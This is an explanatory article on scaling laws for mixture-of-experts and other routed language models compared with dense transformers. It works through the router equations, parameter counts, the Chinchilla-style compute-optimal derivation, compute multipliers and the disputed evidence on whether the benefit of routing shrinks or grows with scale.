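# Scaling laws of mixture-of-experts and other routed neural networks compared with dense transformers

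## Routed networks, dense transformers and what a scaling law says

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. A dense transformer uses all of its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, to process every token. A routed network has many parallel versions of some of its layers, and a small component called the router picks a few of them to process each token. The most common routed network is the mixture of experts (MoE), in which the parallel layers are feed-forward layers called experts.

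In a dense model, doubling the parameters doubles the arithmetic per token. In a routed model, a designer can add experts while barely increasing the arithmetic per token, and the extra experts mostly require more memory. Researchers use scaling laws to study whether this tradeoff becomes more or less favorable as models and training budgets grow. These laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's error from its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. Published studies reach opposite conclusions, and much of the disagreement arises because they hold different quantities equal when comparing the two kinds of model: parameters, arithmetic per token, training tokens or total training compute.

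### From conditional computation to language models

In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) wanted to train much larger networks with the same amount of computation by activating only a small subset of the parameters for each example, which is called conditional computation. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter using the slope of the error with respect to that parameter, but a hard yes-or-no choice has a slope of zero almost everywhere. They compared four ways around this problem on small networks.

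*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea of experts to a 1991 paper by Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton, *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. In the early work the mixture was the whole model, and a typical gate gave every expert some weight, which saved no arithmetic. Shazeer and colleagues made the mixture one layer inside a larger network, gave most experts a weight of exactly zero, and skipped them. They also kept the experts large. Graphics chips are much faster at arithmetic than at branching, so a branch saves time only if it skips a large block of work.

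They tested a recurrent language model, a type that transformers have since displaced, with an MoE layer between two recurrent layers. They kept computation near 8 million multiply-adds per token and ran four experts of about a million parameters each at a time, while raising the number of experts from 4 to 4,096. With 4 experts, all always active, the model did about as well as ordinary networks that used the same amount of computation. With 4,096, its perplexity on the test text was 24 percent lower, a gain that came from adding parameters that are idle for nearly every token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average error per token, so the average error fell by about 0.27.

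### One MoE layer, step by step

In a transformer, the MoE layer replaces the feed-forward layer. Each token reaches it as a vector x of d_model numbers. The router multiplies x by a trained matrix with one column per expert, which gives one score per expert. Shazeer and colleagues also added random noise to the scores to help spread tokens across experts. The router then keeps the k highest scores, sets the others to minus infinity, and applies the softmax function. Softmax turns the k highest scores into positive weights that add up to one and gives every other expert a weight of exactly zero.

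Now the k chosen experts run. Each is a small feed-forward network: one matrix that takes the vector to some inner width, a simple non-linear function, and a second matrix that takes it back to d_model numbers. The layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight:

y = Σ w_i(x) · f_i(x)

Here f_i is the i-th expert and w_i is its weight. The network does not evaluate experts whose weight is zero, which accounts for all of the reduction in computation.

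The weights also let the router learn by ordinary gradient descent along with the rest of the network. Because they multiply the experts' outputs, the gradient of the error flows back through them into the router's matrix. This works in practice, although Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* that the signal is indirect. It measures the effect of giving a chosen expert slightly more or less weight, not the effect of choosing a different expert.

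A router trained only this way tends to collapse. Shazeer and colleagues saw it settle on the same few experts for every input, because a favoured expert gets more training and improves, so the router sends it still more tokens. Uneven loads also cause memory and speed problems when the experts sit on different chips. In a batch of b tokens, each of n experts should get about kb/n of them, but an unbalanced router sends far more to some and almost none to the rest.

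To fix this, they added two penalties to the training objective. The first is the squared coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean, then squared) of the experts' total weights over the batch, which is zero only when all the totals are equal. An expert can still reach a fair total from a few heavily weighted tokens, so the second penalty evens out the number of tokens each expert receives. Clark and colleagues tested two routers that balance the load differently. One solves an approximate matching problem to spread tokens evenly over experts. The other, which has nothing to train, divides the token's index in the vocabulary by the number of experts and uses the remainder to choose the expert.

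### Counting the parameters of a layer

Most of the vocabulary for counting parameters comes from *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024). If a transformer's vectors are 512 numbers long and its dense feed-forward layer has an inner width of 2,048, that layer has 2 × 512 × 2,048 = 2,097,152 parameters, leaving out small bias terms.

A mixture-of-experts layer could replace the dense layer with 32 experts of inner width 512, of which the router picks 4 per token. Each expert has 2 × 512 × 512 = 524,288 parameters. The layer's total parameters, 16.8 million across all 32 experts, determine how much memory it needs. Its active parameters, the 2.1 million in the 4 experts that run for a token, determine the amount of arithmetic. The dense layer has the same number of active parameters, so the two layers need about the same computation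 per token.

Three ratios describe the design. The expansion rate is the total parameters of the MoE layer divided by those of the dense layer it replaces, here 8. The activation ratio is the share of experts that run for one token, here 4 out of 32, or 12.5 percent. A layer with a low activation ratio has high sparsity. Granularity is the inner width of the dense layer divided by that of one expert, here 2,048 / 512 = 4, but some studies define it differently. The number of experts is granularity times expansion rate.

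A designer can change granularity and leave the other two ratios alone:

| Layer | Inner width of one expert | Experts | Experts run per token | Total parameters | Active parameters | Router parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2,048 | – | – | 2.1 million | 2.1 million | 0 |
| MoE, granularity 1 | 2,048 | 8 | 1 | 16.8 million | 2.1 million | 4,096 |
| MoE, granularity 4 | 512 | 32 | 4 | 16.8 million | 2.1 million | 16,384 |
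| MoE, granularity 16 | 128 | 128 | 16 | 16.8 million | 2.1 million | 65,536 |

Smaller experts give the router more combinations to choose from for the same nominal compute. Only the router grows, because it has a column of 512 numbers for each expert. Krajewski and colleagues leave it out of the active parameter count. The router's size is negligible at granularity 4 but equals 3 percent of the active parameters at granularity 16.

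At an expansion rate of 8, the whole model is less than eight times the size of its active part, because attention usually stays dense. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a standard block 12 × d_model² parameters, with 4 × d_model² in attention and 8 × d_model² in the feed-forward layer. In the example, a routed block has 3.1 million active and 17.8 million total parameters, a ratio of 5.7. Clark and colleagues routed only every second feed-forward layer, which lowers the ratio to 3.3. Two papers can therefore report the same expansion rate for models with quite different memory needs.

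### The scaling laws of dense transformers

The error that scaling laws predict is the loss: the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues trained dense transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, when neither data nor training time is the bottleneck, loss falls as a power of the parameter count N:

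L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and how the text is split into tokens. Doubling the model's size multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), about 0.95. The exponent seems fairly robust, since Clark and colleagues got 0.078 for their own dense models with different data and a different tokenizer.

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated the cost by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications of a training run. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token on the forward pass, and the backward pass, which computes the slopes, costs about twice as much again. That makes 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, and a run on D tokens costs about

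F = 6ND

FLOPs are an imperfect measure of training time and cost, but nearly all scaling laws use them. Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their fits that extra compute should go mostly into model size, with the number of parameters N growing as F^0.73 and the number of training tokens D only as F^0.27, where F is the number of training FLOPs.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, running each configuration for several lengths. Kaplan and colleagues had used one learning-rate schedule for all their models (the schedule sets how fast the parameters change during training). A model measured halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends at that point, and this skewed the comparison towards large models. Hoffmann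 and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run and found by three methods that N should grow as F to the power 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, which means parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate.

The third method rests on a formula that most later work on routed models has borrowed, often called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained to test their result:

L(N, D) = c + a/N^α + b/D^β

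The constant c is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training.

The best split of a budget follows in a few lines. Since F = 6ND, a choice of N fixes the tokens at D = F/(6N), and the loss becomes

L = c + a·N^(−α) + b·(6N/F)^β

As N rises, the second term shrinks and the third swells, so there is one minimum in between. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero and multiplying through by N gives

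α·a·N^(−α) = β·b·D^(−β)

At the optimum, what one more percent of parameters would gain equals what the matching one percent fewer tokens would lose. Solving this together with D = F/(6N):

N_opt = q·(F/6)^(β/(α+β))

D_opt = (1/q)·(F/6)^(α/(α+β))

q = (αa/βb)^(1/(α+β))

The two exponents must add up to one, and if α and β are equal, both quantities grow as the square root of the budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule F = 120N², and a budget of 10^24 FLOPs calls for roughly 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times larger that was trained with the same compute on 300 billion tokens. The rule only minimises training loss for a given training budget. A developer who expects heavy use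 of a model has reason to train a smaller one for longer, since it will need less compute to run.

Substituting the optimal N and D back into the law shows how the best reachable loss depends on compute. Both penalty terms turn out to fall at the same rate, so

L_best(F) = c + K·F^(−s), with s = αβ/(α+β)

where K collects all the constants. A model on this curve is compute-optimal. Krajewski and colleagues fitted α = 0.126 and β = 0.127 to their dense models, which gives s = 0.0632. Ten times the compute then removes about 13.5 percent of the loss above the floor.

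### Why routed models need another variable

N appears twice in that derivation. In the term a/N^α it represents the model's capacity, and in the compute budget 6ND it determines the compute per token. In a dense model, both are set by the same parameter count. Clark and colleagues observe that routing separates the two, so no scaling law in parameter count alone can describe routed models. For a routed model, the compute budget is F = 6·N_act·D, where N_act is the number of active parameters, while the loss depends on both active and total parameters.

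The models in the experiment by Shazeer and colleagues all did about the same arithmetic per token, so a law based on active parameters would predict nearly the same loss for 4 experts as for 4,096. That prediction is badly wrong. A law based on total parameters errs the other way, because it gives idle experts the same weight as working ones. Krajewski and colleagues assume that a sparse model is unlikely to beat a dense one with the same total number of parameters, all of them active, which seems reasonable. A routed model should then reach the same loss as a dense model whose size is between the routed model's active and total parameter counts. Clark and colleagues call that size the effective parameter count. Under Kaplan's power law, a routed model whose loss is 5 percent below that of its dense base has an effective count about twice its active one.

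Researchers have added different variables to scaling laws to account for routing. Clark and colleagues wrote the loss first as a function of the dense model's size and the number of experts, then as a function of compute per token and total parameters. Krajewski and colleagues kept the Chinchilla form, fixed the expansion rate at 64 and let the constant *a* depend on granularity.

If expansion rate and granularity stay the same as a model grows, its total parameters are a constant, or nearly constant, multiple r of its active ones. The size term becomes a/(r·N_act)^α, which is the old term with a smaller constant, a/r^α, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. The extra parameters by themselves therefore lower K but don't change s. The two classes can differ in s only if they differ in α or β, which means that routed models respond at a different rate to added size or added tokens.

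### The compute multiplier and the test of exponents

Papers usually summarize a routed model's advantage as a compute multiplier, which some call efficiency leverage. It is the training FLOPs a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the FLOPs a routed model needs to reach the same loss. A multiplier of 3 means the routed model needs a third of the compute. How the multiplier changes with scale depends almost entirely on the scaling-law exponents.

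Let the dense models follow L = c + K_d·F^(−s_d) and the routed ones L = c + K_r·F^(−s_r). At equal loss the floors cancel, which leaves

K_d·F_d^(−s_d) = K_r·F_r^(−s_r)

Solving for the dense budget F_d and dividing by the routed budget F_r gives the multiplier:

m = (K_d/K_r)^(1/s_d) · F_r^(s_r/s_d − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the second factor is 1 and the multiplier is constant, so a routed model that saves two thirds of the compute at 10^22 FLOPs also saves two thirds at 10^26. If s_r is larger than s_d, the multiplier grows as a power of compute, without limit. If s_r is smaller, the multiplier shrinks and reaches 1 at F = (K_d/K_r)^(1/(s_d − s_r)), after which the dense model needs less compute to reach a given loss. On a plot of loss above the floor against compute, with both axes logarithmic, each class is a straight line and the horizontal distance between the lines is the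 logarithm of the multiplier. Equal exponents make the lines parallel, while any difference makes them diverge or cross.

Krajewski and colleagues publish enough constants for this calculation. Their routed models have α = 0.115 and β = 0.147, so s_r = 0.0645, against 0.0632 for the dense ones. The ratio is 1.02, so the multiplier should grow as F^0.02, a factor of 1.26 between 10^20 and 10^25 FLOPs. Their own curve for the multiplier, which also uses the best expert size at each budget and includes the router's operations, rises faster, from 20 to over 40 across that range. By the 6ND count, even their largest routed run used less than 10^20 FLOPs, so all of that growth is extrapolated. The part that comes from the slopes also depends on a 2 percent difference between two fitted exponents, and would vanish if the dense exponent were 0.0645 too.

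The size of a multiplier is nearly as sensitive to error as its trend, because s is so small that the power 1/s is about 16. A routed model that cuts the loss above the floor by 10 percent at equal compute has a multiplier above 5, and a 1 percent error in K changes the multiplier by about 17 percent. The derivation also requires both classes to have the same floor, c. Krajewski and colleagues argue that they should, since the unpredictability of text does not depend on the model, and they use 0.47 for both. Kaplan's law has no floor, and neither does the one that Clark and colleagues built on it, so exponents from those laws aren't comparable with exponents measured above a floor.

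The test also assumes that each class follows one power law over the whole range, which is reasonable for a family of models with a fixed expansion rate. But a developer who raises the expansion rate as the budget grows moves to a lower curve, and the multiplier can then rise even if each curve has the same exponent as the dense models.

### Routed models in late 2026

Large open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download, are now routinely mixtures of experts, and their makers state both parameter counts.

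| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total divided by active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 21 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6 billion | 20 |

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, in November 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives the parameter counts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists the same totals, along with 93 layers, of which only one is dense. Each token activates 16 of 896 experts, or 1.8 percent, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The active share of parameters is higher, at 3.7 percent, because attention and the other unrouted parts run for every token. If all the experts are the same size, the two ratios imply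 that these unrouted parts have about 55 billion parameters, slightly more than half of the active count.

The French company Mistral AI released a preview of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 and opened its weights later that month. Its predecessor, Mistral Large 3 of December 2025, had 675 billion total and 41 billion active parameters. Mistral Large 4 has 56 percent more total parameters and 20 percent more active ones, so most of the growth was in parameters that a given token does not use. The parameter counts come from Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* documentation. The much smaller Mistral Small 4 uses 4 of its 128 experts per token, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* announcement.

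Training tools are also shifting toward MoE models. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes how Ai2, a non-profit research institute, rebuilt its open training software around them and designed it to reach the trillion-parameter range. Dense models persist at small sizes. *Introducing Mistral 3* (Mistral AI, 2025) announced dense models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters alongside Mistral Large 3.

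## The case that routing helps less as models grow

Clark and colleagues, mostly from DeepMind, trained 168 language models to measure how the benefit of routing changes with model size. Routing lowered the loss at every size, but it helped small models much more than large ones. They fitted a formula to the shrinking benefit and extrapolated it to a size at which extra experts would stop helping.

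### The 168 models

*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* compares six dense transformers, with 15 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to 162 routed models. Each dense model has routed versions with 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 experts, under each of three routing methods. A routed version sends each token to one expert in every second feed-forward layer, and each expert is as large as the dense layer it replaces. The largest models store about 200 billion parameters. Every model trained for 250,000 steps on 130 billion tokens.

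The three routing methods differ in how the router learns. Sinkhorn-BASE balances the load across experts by approximate matching. Hashing picks the expert from the token's vocabulary index, so it has nothing to train. The third method trains the router by reinforcement learning. The action is the choice of expert, the reward is the probability that the network then gives to the correct next token, and each update makes choices with above-average rewards more likely.

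Sinkhorn-BASE had the lowest loss overall, followed by reinforcement learning, which came close at small sizes, and then hashing. Clark and colleagues repeated a few runs of the 130-million-parameter model with three random seeds, and the losses differed by at most 0.01. They also published every model's loss at intervals of 10,000 steps, so anyone can refit the curves.

### Building the formula

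Let N be the number of parameters that one token uses, E the number of experts, and all logarithms base 10. Kaplan's power law for dense models is a straight line in logarithms:

log L = a·log N + d

The simplest guess about routing is that, at a fixed N, loss also falls as a power of the number of experts, with some slope b. A routed model with one expert is just the dense model, so the two power laws combine into

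log L = a·log N + b·log E + d

This only works if b is the same at every size, meaning that doubling the experts cuts the loss by the same percentage in a small model as in a large one. Clark's team checked by fitting b separately for each size:

| Base size (N) | Sinkhorn-BASE | Reinforcement learning | Hashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | −0.035 | −0.033 | −0.031 |
| 25 million | −0.031 | −0.031 | −0.029 |
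| 130 million | −0.029 | −0.027 | −0.025 |
| 370 million | −0.024 | −0.022 | −0.021 |
| 1.3 billion | −0.019 | −0.016 | −0.015 |

With Sinkhorn-BASE, doubling the experts lowers the loss by 2.4 percent at 15 million parameters but by only 1.3 percent at 1.3 billion. A formula that uses the same b for every model size misses some losses by more than 0.2, mostly by predicting too low a loss for large models with many experts. That is a big error, since doubling the size of a dense 1.3-billion-parameter model would lower its loss by only about 0.12.

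The slopes in the table shrink roughly in a straight line with log N. Multiplying the two logarithms together gives exactly that behaviour:

log L = a·log N + b·log E + c·log N·log E + d

The slope in experts is now b + c·log N. Since b is negative and c is positive, each tenfold increase in base size moves this slope towards zero by c. The same term makes the slope in base size a + c·log E, so the loss of a model with many experts falls more slowly as its base grows. Separate fits at fixed expert counts confirm this. With Sinkhorn-BASE, the exponent on N is 0.077 for 4 experts and 0.060 for 512. All the models saw the same number of tokens, so training compute is proportional to N. On a plot of loss against compute, the routed line is therefore flatter than the dense one, and the two converge.

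To compare formulas, the team left out one model at a time and predicted its loss from the others. Adding the interaction term cut the error from 0.0080 to 0.0060 for Sinkhorn-BASE and from 0.0090 to 0.0060 for hashing. Fitting each model size separately did better, with an error of 0.0019 for hashing, so the joint formula misses some real differences between sizes.

The measured curves also bend at both ends. With very few experts, fixed overheads such as the load-balancing penalties eat into the gain, and with very many, a router can get worse at its job. The full law therefore replaces E with a bounded version, Ê:

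1/Ê = 1/(E − 1 + (1/E_start − 1/E_max)^(−1)) + 1/E_max

Ê equals E_start with one expert and approaches E_max as E grows. For Sinkhorn-BASE, the fitted E_start is 1.85 and the fitted E_max is 314, so 64 experts count as 54 and 512 count as only 195. Putting a ceiling on Ê hardly improves the fit (the error falls from 0.0060 to 0.0058), but it matters much more for extrapolation. Without the ceiling, a small model could match a dense model of any size by adding experts.

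N and E are not enough to describe a model that sends each token to several experts, or routes a different share of its layers. For those cases Clark and colleagues rewrote the law in terms of F, the compute of one forward pass, and B = P/F, where P is the total number of parameters:

log L = a·log F + b·log B̂ + c·log F·log B̂ + d

A dense model's forward pass takes about 2N operations, so it has B = 1/2, which replaces E = 1 in the law. They then trained extra models with one, two or four experts per token and with a quarter, half or all of the feed-forward layers routed. The lines of equal loss for these variants lie apart when plotted against N and E but nearly coincide when plotted against F and B, with a slight deviation when only a quarter of the layers are routed. The law is therefore not specific to one expert per token or to routing every second layer. However, all these variants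 used full-size experts, so the result does not cover designs with many small experts.

### The effective parameter count

To find a routed model's effective parameter count, N̄, set the loss of a dense model of size N̄ equal to the loss of a routed model with base N and E experts. The constant d cancels. Writing α(E) for the slope in base size, a + c·log E, and collecting terms gives

log N̄ = [α(Ê)·log N + b·(log Ê − log E_start)] / α(E_start)

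For Sinkhorn-BASE the published coefficients are a = −0.082, b = −0.108 and c = 0.009. With 64 experts, log Ê is 1.731 and log E_start is 0.266, so

α(E_start) = −0.082 + 0.009 × 0.266 = −0.0796

α(Ê) = −0.082 + 0.009 × 1.731 = −0.0664

log N̄ = 0.8345·log N + 1.986

Routing makes a base model of 1 billion parameters (log N = 9) act like a dense model of about 3.1 billion (log N̄ = 9.50). A base of 10 billion acts like a dense model about 2.1 times its size. A base of 100 billion acts like a dense model of about 146 billion (log N̄ = 11.17), which is less than 1.5 times its size.

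These gains are compute multipliers only for a fixed number of training tokens. The dense equivalent trains on the same 130 billion tokens, so a model three times the size needs three times the compute. A developer free to choose both size and tokens might train a dense model to the same loss with less compute.

The memory that routing requires does not shrink as its benefit does. With every second feed-forward layer routed 64 ways, a model stores roughly 22 times as many parameters as it uses for one token. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would therefore store about 2.2 trillion to match the loss of a dense model with 146 billion.

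### The cutoff

The slope in experts, b + c·log N, reaches zero when

log N_cutoff = −b/c

At this size the number of experts makes no difference to the loss. Above it, the formula has extra experts raising the loss, and the best design is dense. The effective parameter count can be written in terms of the cutoff:

N̄ / N = (N_cutoff / N)^k, with k = c·(log Ê − log E_start) / |α(E_start)|

For 64 Sinkhorn experts, k is 0.166, so the gain shrinks by about a third with every tenfold increase in base size. Adding experts raises k but does not move the cutoff. With an unlimited number of experts, k would reach only 0.252, and the 1-billion-parameter base would perform like a dense model with 5.7 billion parameters. A routed model with a base below the cutoff therefore cannot outperform a dense model of the cutoff size.

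Clark and colleagues report cutoffs of 937 billion parameters for Sinkhorn-BASE, 85 billion for reinforcement learning and 83 billion for hashing. Dividing their published coefficients gives something else:

| Routing method | b | c | Reported cutoff | Cutoff from the published b and c | Range that rounding allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinkhorn-BASE | −0.108 | 0.009 | 937 billion | 1 trillion | 0.2 to 6 trillion |
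| Reinforcement learning | −0.126 | 0.012 | 85 billion | 32 billion | 11 to 100 billion |
| Hashing | −0.136 | 0.012 | 83 billion | 220 billion | 69 to 740 billion |

The reported figures presumably come from unrounded coefficients, and all three fall inside the last column, so the discrepancy is rounding in the third decimal place. But the cutoff is a poor guide to where routing stops helping, because it moves by a factor of 30 when its inputs change by less than 0.001. It also depends on the choice of formula. The same team's fit without the ceiling on experts puts the Sinkhorn-BASE cutoff near 4 trillion, and another of their fits puts it near 300 billion. The team itself warns that an error in the second decimal place of b moves the cutoff by orders of magnitude.

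The cutoffs are also extrapolated far beyond the sweep, whose largest base model had 1.3 billion parameters, about one sixty-fifth of the two lower cutoffs and one seven-hundredth of the highest. The team trained one larger model, with a base of 7 billion parameters, 64 experts and a router trained by reinforcement learning, and it beat its dense counterpart by a wide margin. If b had differed by just 0.01, the predicted cutoff for this method would have been 9 billion, and the gain at 7 billion should have been close to zero. The run therefore makes a much lower cutoff unlikely. However, its batch size and other settings differed from the sweep's, so it cannot show whether the gain at 7 billion matches the prediction.

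A subtler problem is that the law has no floor on the loss. If doubling the experts removed the same percentage of the loss above the floor at every model size, the percentage cut in total loss would still shrink as models grew, because the floor would make up more of the total. The fit would then show a positive c even though the compute multiplier was constant, so the fit can't separate this effect from a real decline in the benefit of routing. With a floor of 0.47, the value that Krajewski and colleagues use, the effect would flatten the slope in experts by about 7 percent between the smallest and largest models, while the measured slope for Sinkhorn-BASE fell by 46 percent. With a floor of 1.6, it would flatten the slope by about 43 percent, nearly the whole decline.

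### A second set of measurements

One way around this problem is to skip the formula and compare how much compute each class needed to reach the same loss. Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues at Meta AI did this in *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021). They trained dense models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters and four routed models built on the 125-million, 355-million, 1.3-billion and 6.7-billion designs. The routed models had 512 experts in every second feed-forward layer and sent each token to two of them, so they took 19 to 30 percent more compute to train than their dense counterparts. Their total size ranged from 15 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. Every model trained on 300 billion tokens.

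For a given perplexity, they interpolated between neighbouring models to estimate the FLOPs that each class needed, and divided the dense figure by the routed one. They did this for held-out text from the training corpus (in-domain) and for the Pile, a public collection of 22 kinds of text that includes code, patents and emails. Applying their method to their published perplexities gives these gains (one ZFLOP is 10^21 FLOPs):

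| Dense model matched | Its training compute | Gain on in-domain text | Gain on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 3.6 ZFLOPs | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 7.1 ZFLOPs | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| 6.7 billion | 17.1 ZFLOPs | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| 13 billion | 32.7 ZFLOPs | 9.9 | 2.1 |

On the Pile, the gain from routing halves as compute grows about ninefold, which is the decline that Artetxe and colleagues emphasise. On one of the Pile's 22 parts, a set of mathematics problems, dense models overtake routed ones in compute efficiency. The 1.1-trillion-parameter routed model scored a perplexity of 7.63 there, against 7.66 for its dense counterpart, but used 30 percent more compute. By the same interpolation, a dense model would have needed about 18.5 ZFLOPs to reach 7.63, while the routed model used 22.3.

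On in-domain text, the gain rises and then falls to a level still above where it started, so there is no steady decline. That column omits the largest routed model because no dense model matches its perplexity of 6.80; the best dense model reaches only 8.97. Clark and colleagues describe this study as in line with their own. But they measured loss on text that matches the training distribution, so the in-domain column is the closest comparison, and it doesn't support their finding. It isn't strong evidence against it either, because it includes only four routed models.

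Artetxe and colleagues add that they tested only one routed configuration, with hyperparameters copied from dense models. Their routed models may therefore have been further from optimal than the dense ones, and that disadvantage could well change with model size.

### What the argument needs

The case for diminishing returns is stronger if it relies on the table of slopes instead of the cutoff. In that table, extra experts have less effect at each step up in model size, whether the router is trained by gradient descent, trained by reinforcement learning or not trained. The benefit also declines on the Pile, a different dataset, with more than twice as many tokens. If the trend holds, routing saves the smallest share of compute in the largest training runs, while the memory it requires stays at the same multiple of the active parameters. A developer could reasonably switch to dense models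 well before the gain falls to 1, since saving a third of the compute may not be worth 22 times the storage.

Whether the trend holds depends heavily on the number of training tokens. Clark and colleagues stress that their numbers are valid only at 130 billion tokens, and they expect the cutoff to rise with more. To test this, they trained some hash-routed versions of their smallest model for a million steps, four times the usual length. The extra training lowered the dense version's loss by 0.05 and the 512-expert version's by 0.07, so routing gained from longer training, at least at that size. The slope of loss against the number of experts also depended on how far a model had got through its learning-rate schedule, so even a fixed token count doesn't determine it. At the highest cutoff, a model would see about one token for every seven active parameters, against the usual rule of 20 tokens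 per parameter. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the cutoff to the fixed token count and the fixed size of the experts.

Clark and colleagues concluded from their law that routing should remain beneficial up to base models of more than 900 billion parameters, and they recommended 64 to 128 experts for any model in the range they tested. In a conference talk, they said the limits were not fundamental to routing and called the decline in its benefit very slow. Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022), in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*, took the same figure as the point where the benefit ends, though they too tied it to the number of training tokens and suggested repeating the analysis with longer training.

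Whether current models exceed the reported cutoffs depends on the routing method. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 104 billion active parameters, is above the cutoffs for hashing and reinforcement learning and far below the one for Sinkhorn-BASE. It activates 16 of 896 experts per token, a design quite unlike those in the sweep, so the choice to use routing at that size is weak evidence about whether the law was right for the models it described.

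Under this law, a router with a lower c would lose less of its benefit as models grow. Clark and colleagues identify c as the number future work should reduce, and Sinkhorn-BASE, the best of their three methods, already has the lowest value. If a routing method brought c to zero, extra experts would cut the loss by the same percentage at every model size, and the compute multiplier would stay constant.

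## The case that routing helps more as training compute grows

Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens and made every expert as large as the dense layer it replaced. Two later groups dropped both restrictions, and both concluded that the compute multiplier rises with the training budget. At 10^20 FLOPs, one group's law predicts a multiplier of 20 and the other's about 4.5. Most of the rise predicted by both laws occurs at budgets far larger than those of the runs used to fit them.

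### Adding tokens and expert size to the law

Krajewski and colleagues trained over 100 transformers, most of them with a mixture of experts in every feed-forward layer. The routed models had 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters and trained on 16 to 130 billion tokens of web text. The expansion rate was 64, as Clark and colleagues had recommended, and granularity ran from 1 to 16. Because attention stayed dense, total parameters were about 43 times active parameters, which ranged from 3 to 85 million per token. The dense models covered the same range of active sizes. Each expert picked its tokens, instead of each token picking its experts as is usual, which guarantees equal loads.

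To build the law, they took the Chinchilla form and asked which of its constants change with granularity. The floor should not, since it belongs to the text. Longer training lowered the loss by almost the same amount at every granularity, so they left the token term alone too. Only the size term remained:

L(N, D, G) = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and G is the granularity. The dense law is the same but without the granularity term.

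| Constant | Routed models | Dense models |
|---|---|---|
| a (size) | 18.1 | 16.3 |
| α (size exponent) | 0.115 | 0.126 |
| b (tokens) | 30.8 | 26.7 |
| β (token exponent) | 0.147 | 0.127 |
| g (granularity) | 2.1 | – |
| γ (granularity exponent) | 0.58 | – |
| c (floor) | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Raising granularity from 1 to 16 lowers the numerator of the size term from 20.2 to 18.5. Infinitely small experts would lower it only to 18.1, so most of the gain comes from the first few splits. The fit's typical error in loss is 0.015.

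Loss falls faster with training tokens in routed models than in dense transformers, but more slowly with total parameters. The smaller parameter exponent is unsurprising because each token uses only a small share of the parameters.

### Spending a budget

Small experts need a larger router, and Krajewski and colleagues charge for it. For a block whose vectors have d numbers, they count

FLOPs per token = 6 × 12d² + 14 × 64 × G × d

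The first part is the usual 6 operations for each active parameter. The second is the router, which has d parameters for each of its 64 × G experts. They assume 14 operations per router parameter, 6 for the matrix multiplication and 8 for moving tokens to the experts and back. Dividing the second part by the first gives the router's overhead, 12.4 × G/d. With vectors of 384 numbers, a granularity of 16 adds 52 percent to the arithmetic and a granularity of 8 adds 26 percent. When they timed models of that width on Nvidia A100 chips, granularity 8 did best, and the routing overhead cancelled the advantage of 16.

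For each budget, they then searched numerically for the model size, token count and granularity with the lowest predicted loss. The last two columns below come from putting that loss into the published scaling law for dense models and solving for the dense run that reaches it with the least compute.

| Active parameters | Tokens | Granularity | Training FLOPs | Predicted loss | Dense FLOPs for the same loss | Multiplier |
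|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.4 billion | 8 | 3.0 × 10^18 | 3.133 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 16 |
| 1 billion | 29 billion | 16 | 1.9 × 10^20 | 2.491 | 3.6 × 10^21 | 19 |
| 7 billion | 138 billion | 32 | 6.5 × 10^21 | 2.076 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 21 |
| 70 billion | 941 billion | 32 | 4.2 × 10^23 | 1.694 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 24 |
| 1 trillion | 7.9 trillion | 64 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 1.367 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 28 |

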